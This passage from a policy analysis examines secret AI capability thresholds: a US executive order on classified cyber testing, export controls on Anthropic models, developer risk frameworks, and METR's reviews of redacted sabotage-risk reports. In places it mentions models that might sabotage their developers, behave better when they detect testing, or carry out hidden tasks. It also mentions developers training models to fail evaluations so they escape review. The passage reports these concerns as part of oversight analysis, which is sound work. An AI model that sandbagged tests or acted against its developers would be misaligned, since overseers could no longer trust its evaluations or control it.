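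Members of parliament may be even more deferential. Those in the governing parties have political reasons to accept the government's view, and in 2020 most German politicians wanted to end a damaging conflict with the EU. The Bundestag may well have been right, but its vote is weak evidence of that. The constitutional court then deferred to the Bundestag, so no court tested the ECB's confidential reasoning.

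A rule that decides who loses when evidence is missing relies less on the reviewer's expertise or courage. The EU judges could reject three of the five allegations against Kadi without understanding al-Qaeda's finances, because the Commission had produced nothing to support them. Applying such a rule strictly to safety limits could be dangerous, since a sound limit might be lost when an intelligence agency refused to share its file. The German court's deadline was more cautious, because it left the bond purchases in place while the ECB explained them. A court could give a rule-setting body the same kind of deadline, but require it to satisfy a reviewer who has seen the evidence and heard someone argue against it.

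## The classified threshold for frontier AI models in the United States

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced its model Mythos and offered it first to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available. Such models can find serious flaws in software and exploit them without human help. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, these models changed the Trump administration's view of whether the government should be involved with the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems. On 2 June the President signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 directs officials to set a capability threshold for AI models and to test them against it in secret.

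The power to set this threshold comes only from the President's instructions to the departments under him, because Congress passed no law for it. The seat-belt and nuclear regulators, by contrast, made their rules under statutes.

### What section 3 says

The order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the test and a framework for using it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and gathers electronic intelligence, while CISA helps to protect civilian networks. CISA may have been the weakest of the three, because the administration had cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a legal think tank.

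Clause (a) requires "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". Benchmarking means giving every model the same tasks and scoring the results. Officials must also decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The clause mentions only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave unusual help with biological weapons would apparently not be covered.

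The word "classified" describes the testing process, not the threshold. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief by a non-profit group that is suing for records about the order, argues that only the testing method has to be classified. That is a fair reading, and officials could publish the threshold without breaching the order. But the number alone might not help much. If a model is covered once it scores 70% on a secret exam, a developer still cannot predict whether its next model will be covered. A useful public threshold would have to describe in words what a covered model can do.

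The clause continues, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The Director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement. "Such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that the NSA would then set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

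Officials may share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but nobody has a right to see them, and the clause does not mention Congress or the public. A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without being told why.

Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework. Developers who take part can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early to protect critical infrastructure. The government's access lasts up to 30 days, which Mondaq says replaced a proposed 90. The public could wait longer than that, because the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have it before the public does. For example, a developer that planned to supply its partners on 1 March could give the government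 access on 30 January, and the public might get the model in March or in June.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause applies only to section 3, however, and section 5 preserves whatever powers departments have under other laws.

### The case for hiding the test

Even critics of the order accept that some of the test should be secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls security review before release reasonable in principle, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says that evaluations should not give attackers useful information. An official could make a much stronger case for secrecy than these critics do.

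The most realistic way to test whether a model can break into a power company's network is to give it tasks that use real software flaws, including some that nobody has fixed yet. Anyone who obtained the tasks could exploit those flaws, and the model's successful answers would be working instructions for an attack. A criminal could use this hazardous evidence far more easily than the bird flu papers, because using those required a laboratory. The tasks might also show foreign governments which techniques the NSA knows and which it finds difficult.

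The threshold may be sensitive even without the tasks. If officials set it at models that can defeat a certain type of industrial control system, publishing it would reveal to attackers that the country cannot yet defend those systems.

Secrecy also keeps the test accurate. A developer that had seen the benchmark could train its model on the tasks, and would be tempted to make it fail because a low score avoids review. Even if the tasks stayed hidden, a company that knew the exact threshold could aim to score just below it.

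The government also depends on developers to lend it valuable unreleased products, and they might refuse if the results or their customers' names could become public. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find out who has access to a model that nobody else has. A published ranking of models by hacking ability would help criminals choose a tool.

Officials could make all these arguments in public without revealing any of the tasks, as second-order publicity requires. Together the arguments make a convincing case for hiding the tasks, the detailed results, the partners' names and perhaps the exact threshold. They do little to justify hiding a general definition of a covered model, the deadlines for review or the number of models reviewed. The argument about weak defences comes closest to justifying this, because even naming a type of attack reveals something, but the nuclear regulator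 names types of attack in its public regulation.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding errors in the test. A benchmark may overrate a model that does well on isolated puzzles but poorly in a real network, or underrate one that needs better tools to perform well.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic. Its Bureau of Industry and Security gave the company 90 minutes to comply with a directive, according to Protect Democracy. As a result, customers worldwide lost access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls usually restrict sending goods or technology abroad, and Protect Democracy says the government had never used them to control access to a model.

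Access to Mythos 5 returned first for an undisclosed group of trusted partners. The Bureau lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. (De Mooy counts 19 days, presumably by including both the first and the last.)

De Mooy describes the shutdown as a government decision "without published criteria or a defined path for reinstatement". The Bureau may have explained itself to Anthropic in private, but that would not help a bank or hospital that had built its services on the models and lost them without warning.

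The simplest of several explanations for the action is that officials believed the models were dangerous and that the government had to act quickly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. The short deadline is consistent with an emergency. The quick reversal could mean that someone had dealt with the danger, or that the government and the company had settled a dispute.

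The second account is retaliation against Anthropic. Since February the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company, which it wanted to designate a "supply chain risk". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) accuses the administration of punishing AI companies that set limits on how their technology may be used. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over the government's testing unit. Some officials thought the fight with Anthropic was the cause. This suggests that officials had a motive to punish the company, but not that they acted on it in June.

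The Center for American Progress also sees the directive as an implicit threat to other developers. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, and said the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July there were reports that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI's caution is evidence of the directive's effect rather than its purpose, since an order issued for honest security reasons would have frightened other companies too. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns.

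Published reasons would have helped outsiders choose between these accounts. If the Bureau had named the capability that alarmed it, people could have asked whether any rival's model had it too and whether the Bureau treated that rival the same way.

The Center for American Progress calls the June action a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to create licensing. The action did not strictly contradict that promise, which covers only section 3, because the Bureau acted under another power. But developers will find it harder to treat a review as voluntary if another office can take their models off the market.

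### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework around the start of August. WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed this without describing the contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would get the details and that the order does not require publication. Another official told Axios that the details were unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

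The public therefore depends on leaks. Protect Democracy summarises press reports that the framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying system, with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security. The framework apparently does not define these terms clearly. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with a log of who uses it and restrictions on the company's employees. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model.

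The reported framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. This needs an explanation, because the case for checking a model before release seems stronger when nobody can recall it once people have copied it. Officials may have worried about burdening American open models while Chinese developers are releasing their own. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether that was the reason or whether anyone considered the case for including open models.

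On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, its legal basis and the names of participants. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that it asked for a court order to disclose the unclassified records by the end of that month. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September. Later that month Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, which still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

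The government's refusal came on 30 October, with an index of 30 records it was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date (2026) | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
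| A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

Officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they began choosing who would get early access before they had finished writing the rules. The record on legal authority is a draft written before the President signed the order. The government may be entitled to keep its lawyers' advice private, but it could name the law it relies on without disclosing that advice.

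The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified, yet in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps the official was speaking loosely, or someone classified the text later. The October letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that no part of the records could reasonably be separated and released. That is hard to believe of all seven pages, since the framework presumably repeats parts of the public order, such as the 30-day limit.

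A judge could test the claim by reading the framework in private, as the D.C. Circuit did with the pages on power-line broadband that the FCC had blanked out. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. If Protect Democracy won, it would get only documents that already exist, because the Freedom of Information Act does not require anyone to write down why the threshold is where it is.

### The government's testing centre

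The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tested AI models and published assessments of their performance. On 5 May the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre new models before release. Within a week the announcement was gone from the department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

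In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing models internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given the centre's existing work to a new group. OpenAI defended the centre. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the release of new products.

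A short pause in publishing was defensible because, until officials decided which cyber results to classify, the centre might have published something they later wanted to keep secret. But officials finished the framework in early August, and the centre had still not resumed publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

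By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. One director had lasted a few days and the next a few months. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the President would bring it more money and attention.

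The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where NHTSA, the agency from the seat-belt case, crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The centre's reports could have been a partial check on the secret threshold. If the centre had reported that one model was better at hacking than another, and the government had restricted only the weaker one, people could have asked why.

In early November the framework was still secret, and the administration had not said how it would monitor the voluntary safety accord that leading AI companies had signed at the White House in September. The President had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that such appointments treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and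 secrecy.

### Limits on judicial review

For several legal reasons, the officials who review AI models may never have to defend their explanations in court, as NHTSA did.

The largest obstacle to judicial review is probably that the scheme is voluntary. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review only final agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company was apparently legally free to refuse, so a court might treat the request as mere advice.

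Judges sometimes treat nominally voluntary advice as compulsory. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated a state commission's "advice" to book distributors as censorship because it carried a threat of prosecution. However, that was a free-speech case, and it required someone to sue. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has a strong reason not to.

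The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court. If reviewers kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not sue them merely for exceeding the order's 30-day limit.

The President's own decisions have further protection. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Act, so courts cannot review his decisions as arbitrary and capricious, though they can still hear constitutional claims. This protects the order itself, but it does not clearly protect a decision by the Director of the NSA, because the NSA is an agency. The administration might avoid this problem by having the Director recommend and the President decide.

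The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau's main source of power, exempts most action under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. If the Bureau relied on that law in June, Anthropic could not have used the test from the seat-belt case. The company might still have argued that the Bureau had exceeded its powers, or had denied it due process as the government did to Ralls, the wind-farm company. Ninety minutes is little time to answer any evidence, although courts often let officials act first in an emergency and hear objections afterwards. Legion LegalTech sued the United States on 23 June, a week before the Bureau lifted the controls, and Protect Democracy cites its complaint when discussing the directive.

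A challenger who overcame these obstacles would still face classified evidence about what a model might do, and judges would probably defer to the government's prediction, as they did in *TikTok*.

### The order and the five questions

A reader of section 3 knows only that the rule concerns hacking, because the definition of a covered model is in the unpublished framework or the classified test. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the rule covers among the things outsiders did not know. A developer that has not seen the framework cannot tell before training whether its model will need review.

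The evidence for the threshold is classified test results. The government has published no gist of them, and it silenced the centre whose reports might have partly replaced one. It also hasn't explained why it set the threshold where it did. To do so, it would have to state how much help to attackers is too much and how much a delay harms defenders, who could use the same models to repair their software.

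One official, the Director, makes the decision, so there is no vote to publish. The Director must consult other agencies, but the order does not require anyone to record those agencies' objections. The press has reported a dispute about who should run the tests but has said very little about whether officials disagreed over the threshold.

As with the nuclear rule, the regulated companies have the best access. Participating companies were told about the framework and may also receive assessments of their own models. The order does not assign an auditor, a court or a committee of Congress to check the threshold. According to the Center for American Progress, several senators had to write to the administration to ask what the framework contained.

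### A public screen and a secret test

De Mooy proposes a way to make the rule predictable without publishing the test. Export rules have long used public numbers to show companies which products need attention, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. For common types of encryption, the US rules set the threshold at a secret key length of 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. An exporter can check the key length to find out whether the rules apply, without the threshold revealing to a foreign government which codes the NSA can break.

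The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training. De Mooy notes that an earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also use, and that the EU uses 10²⁵. Developers know this figure in advance, but it is a poorer measure than key length. The length of a key directly affects how hard it is to guess, whereas computation is only one of the things that determine a model's ability. If a developer finds a way to get the same performance from a quarter of the computation, a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations needs only 5 × 10²⁵ and falls below the American threshold, although it is just as good at hacking. Further training after the main run can also add dangerous skills with little extra computation.

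De Mooy would therefore use the public number only as a screen to decide which models officials test, and the secret test to decide which of those are covered. A low screen is safer, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test, while a miss could let a dangerous model through. Officials could also publish a screen in words, such as the ability to break into a defended company network without human help. That would resemble the public half of the nuclear rule, and attackers would probably learn little from it. Companies might still try to stay below the screen, so officials would need the power to test suspicious models that fall outside it.

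### Written decisions and yearly figures

De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while officials gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons based on published standards. The developer would receive an explanation of the evidence with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to another part of the government.

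Giving a gist of the evidence should work better for decisions about particular models than for the threshold, because a developer knows its own model well enough to respond. If officials wrote that the model had broken into a test network with the help of a certain tool, the developer could reply that the public version would not include the tool. It could not give that answer if officials said only that the model was dangerous.

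If the 30 days ran out without a decision, De Mooy would let the developer release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their grounds. This would stop officials from blocking a product by doing nothing. But an understaffed team might run out of time and let a dangerous model through, so the proposal depends on giving reviewers enough staff and a lawful way to extend the review.

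For the public, she proposes yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, along with prompt notice of any restriction. If officials failed to report, they would have to tell Congress or an inspector general (an internal watchdog). Without revealing anything about the test, the figures could show whether reviews regularly overran or nearly always ended in approval, though not whether the decisions were right.

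### Outside assessors and Congress

The Federation of American Scientists wants to separate setting the standard from checking it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

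Such assessors could find technical errors that the NSA missed. They would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already gives them contracts. The proposal would be stronger if the assessors also reported to someone outside the department, as the cleared auditors in the nuclear case reported to Congress.

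The Federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody outside knew how they had qualified. The Center for American Progress describes how an administration could secretly give a new model to its own party's national committee before an election but not to the other party's. Public criteria limited to organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure would exclude both committees. If the partners' names stayed secret, though, an auditor with security clearance would have to check that officials had followed the criteria.

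The administration could adopt all these measures on its own, but a later President could drop them just as easily. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to override a restriction on a model. It calls two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address some of these issues. De Mooy mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress after receiving a report of a serious incident, and says the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add independent audits.

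The override would be the hardest part to use. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto. Judicial review would be more practical, but Congress would have to grant it explicitly for export controls on AI models, because the exemption in the 2018 Act would otherwise continue to apply. Congress could let the government restrict a dangerous model at once and require it to defend its reasons within a few weeks to a judge with access to the classified evidence.

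## AI developers' own thresholds, redacted reports and disclosure laws

The secret federal threshold covers only hacking. AI developers write the thresholds for most other dangerous abilities themselves, usually in a public "framework" that describes how they test their models and what they will do if one is dangerous. Twelve developers had published such a framework by the end of 2025. No legislature delegated this power to them, and nobody can ask an American court to set aside a company's threshold as arbitrary and capricious.

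A company may still owe people its reasons, because it has promised to give them or because a statute requires it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework in which the company promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. A company may also let an outside reviewer read secret evidence under a contract that limits what the reviewer can publish. In California, a 2025 law known as SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is legally unclear what counts as a breach. SB 53 also lets each company set its own thresholds.

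### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new kinds of weapon.

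Several footnotes make CB-2 more precise. The weapon must be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The model's users are a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, they would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. With its help, they must be able to do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it. The baseline is a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. These details are far more specific than the nuclear regulator's phrase about what private guards can "reasonably be expected" to defend against, and an attacker could learn nothing useful from them.

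On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has fewer. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous public model.

Anthropic based the decision on human-run and automated tests. Two of the automated tests were relevant to CB-2. In one, the model had to analyse and design sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. In the other, it had to predict whether altered versions of a virus's protein shell could still enclose the virus's genes. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy.

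MCNAIR (2026), an outside group that reviewed the public evidence for the decision, wanted stronger evidence. As far as it knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was the RNA task, introduced by Anthropic in May with an earlier model. The group urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and arrange independent assessments of the risk. Its criticism is persuasive because the threshold covers the whole process of making a weapon, and a model's score on designing sequences may overstate or understate how much it could help a team with the rest of that process.

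The public learns little about disagreement inside Anthropic. Under the company's policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. They must pass on colleagues' criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board's members, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish those criticisms. A reader of the system card therefore cannot tell whether "some uncertainty" means that everyone was slightly unsure or that some experts thought the model had crossed the threshold.

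### A change of wording in May

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that it had revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier version covered AI that could "significantly help" the people who might build such weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its models might give these people significant uplift, meaning help beyond what they could get elsewhere, but did not meet the new threshold. Anyone applying the old wording to the same evidence could easily have concluded that the models had crossed the old threshold.

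There is a good argument for the change, because "significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify. If a shortage of experts is what prevents these weapons, it makes sense to ask whether a model can replace the experts. But the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that Anthropic now looks only at that route. He expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless to change the threshold or find another way round it. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but thinks they should need much better evidence to do so when a model is about to cross a threshold.

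Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Fox*, an American agency in Anthropic's position would have had to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. Anthropic acknowledged the change and published a marked-up copy of the policy, but it gave the reason in half a sentence on its policy page. A fuller explanation would have covered why help that falls short of replacing an expert no longer needs extra protection, and whether any existing model met the old definition.

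The change also affects Anthropic less than one might expect. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic would plan to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on detecting such weapons. The policy recommends much stronger security for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

### OpenAI's use of its Critical level

OpenAI handled its doubts about GPT-6 Astra differently. Its framework has two levels for dangerous hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model. It began releasing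 the model two days later but gave only a small group access to its full hacking abilities.

At first, OpenAI took uncertainty as a reason to prepare for the higher level, while Anthropic stayed with the lower one. This does not prove that OpenAI was more careful, because the evidence available in cybersecurity and biology is very different. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in, but nobody will build a new pathogen to test a model's advice, so doubts about biology are harder to resolve.

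A company that places its own model in the highest category is in one respect more believable than a company that clears its own model, because the highest category brings restrictions. But that classification can also be good publicity, since customers who defend computer networks may want the model its maker considers most capable.

### Evidence that is safe to publish

Developers can publish some evidence about dangerous abilities without publishing anything dangerous. Anthropic's tests with RNA and the gene-therapy virus are proxy tests, which use a harmless task to measure a skill that a weapon-maker would need. The company can describe the task and publish the scores, and other scientists can judge whether the task is a good substitute.

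Critics will then ask what score would count as crossing the threshold. Suppose one model designs working sequences in 40% of attempts and the next does so in 60%. Neither figure shows that either model can replace a specialist unless someone has measured specialists on the same task or explained the connection in some other way. If the company chooses the passing score after seeing the result, the test does little to limit its discretion. Tests also stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, which The Next Web says had happened to Anthropic's clearest evaluations by August.

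Developers can also publish totals instead of the underlying material. In its August report, for example, Anthropic disclosed that the filters that block its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models' answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Publishing the exchanges themselves could have released information the filters were meant to block.

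Anthropic instead used another of its models to search the conversations and published the results, as reported by The Next Web. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

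An outsider can use these numbers to judge how much the sample shows. About 378 transcripts came from the exercises, and staff read 30 of them. If 19 of the 378 (5%) had been real attempts to get a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed every one of them about one time in five. The sample is therefore evidence against widespread misuse, but it could easily have missed a few cases. To judge the search as a whole, an outsider would also need to know how often the model failed to flag a dangerous conversation.

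The most secretive option is for a government to run a classified test and report only the outcome. Anthropic has used this option to assess nuclear weapons risks. It explained in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, tested its models and gave the company only general results and guidance. Anthropic did not publish the results. Even the company cannot see all the evidence about its own model, which is reasonable because the government knows far more about nuclear weapons and has lawful reasons for restricting what it knows.

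Readers learn very little from this, however. "The model passed" could mean that it had no secret information, or that it had some but not the important secrets. Without revealing any nuclear information, the agency could state which stages of making a weapon the test covered, how the model compared with an educated person using the internet, and whether the agency had tried hard to get around the model's safeguards.

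### What METR found behind the redactions

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, has read several of Anthropic's reports before redaction. The first was a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model might act against its developers' wishes in a way that later contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) withheld some passages because it did not think the benefit to the public justified publishing them. It showed them to METR, its own technical staff and an internal team that challenges the company's safety claims, and it asked METR and the internal team to comment on the redactions. METR (2025) also received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

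METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6, assessed Anthropic's redactions in more detail. METR asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the company.

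Anthropic had removed five passages, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR broadly agreed but found both labels slightly wrong. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The public-safety redaction also protected the company's own security, and METR thought the label should have mentioned this. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that the company could have released part of one passage with fairly little downside.

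These are small corrections, but only someone who had read the missing text could have made them. METR's main criticisms, however, were of arguments that anyone could read. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its employees to show that the model's abilities were limited, and METR doubted that such a survey would detect a worrying new ability. It also thought the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested. METR still agreed with the company's overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and the redacted text had little influence on its views.

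The review also shows that rules on redaction do not cover facts the author leaves out from the start, a loophole Judge Tatel had noticed in the power-line case. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and some of the answers were important. It told METR that an automated check of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems. Neither fact had been redacted, because Anthropic had never put it in the report. METR published both, but it did not review whether the report should have included everything Anthropic had disclosed privately.

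METR has also disagreed more seriously with Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was little risk of catastrophe from models doing AI research by themselves. METR published its original review together with the updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Readers could therefore compare METR's objections with the company's revised explanation.

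In a separate exercise in February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the outset that, except where the text says otherwise, no company withheld anything important to METR's conclusions. With one such sentence, a reviewer who has seen everything can tell readers whether the missing material would have changed the result, and can do so more credibly than the company could by describing its own redactions.

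### When Anthropic has to involve an outsider

Anthropic's policy sets sensible rules for such reviewers. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on working for it and similar firms. They receive the full report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They may not publish its confidential information, but may otherwise criticise the report and the company's conduct.

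The policy requires such a review only if the report omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions and also covers a "highly capable" model. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If a future model reached CB-2 but could not yet do the work of Anthropic's researchers, Anthropic could black out most of the evidence about weapons, and the policy would not require anyone outside the company to read it.

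The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time but, according to The Next Web, had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice a misleading redaction. But they work for the company, and most of them stand to gain if its models sell.

### Reasons for withholding, and the replies

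Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy among its reasons for redacting. The public safety argument is the strongest, for the same reasons as in the bird flu case, where officials never found a workable way to give the details only to trusted scientists. Commercial secrecy is also better justified than critics sometimes allow, because a description of how a company trained its model could help a competitor with weaker safeguards catch up.

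Companies can use the public's acceptance of secrecy on safety grounds to withhold information that is only commercially sensitive. In the one report for which METR has described every redaction, four of the five were commercial. A published label giving the reason for each redaction is therefore useful, even if it is very general, because people may accept secrecy about a pathogen but object to secrecy about a training method.

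Critics also reply that companies often remove more than they need to. Anthropic's August report left out one incident completely. Before publication, the company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the draft. The review, which Anthropic published, rated the incident among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended. It suggested that the report could have included an abstract version of the incident, and described the public record as "poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the company's estimate of the risk from misbehaving models, which the main report put at "low" instead of "very low".

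This was an unusual way for the public to learn of a dispute, and a poor substitute for publishing the dissent. Nobody outside the company knows who disagreed or why. A model that belongs to the company is also not an independent reviewer, a limitation noted in the generated text, and Anthropic decided which files it could read. Still, the company published criticism that it could have deleted. thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports, but this one changed his mind because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed so many mistakes.

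### Redaction rules in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 was the first American statute to regulate what large AI developers may redact. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Legislators later replaced much of its text with provisions modelled on California's, but the original version is a useful alternative because it gave officials more access. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice.

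| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
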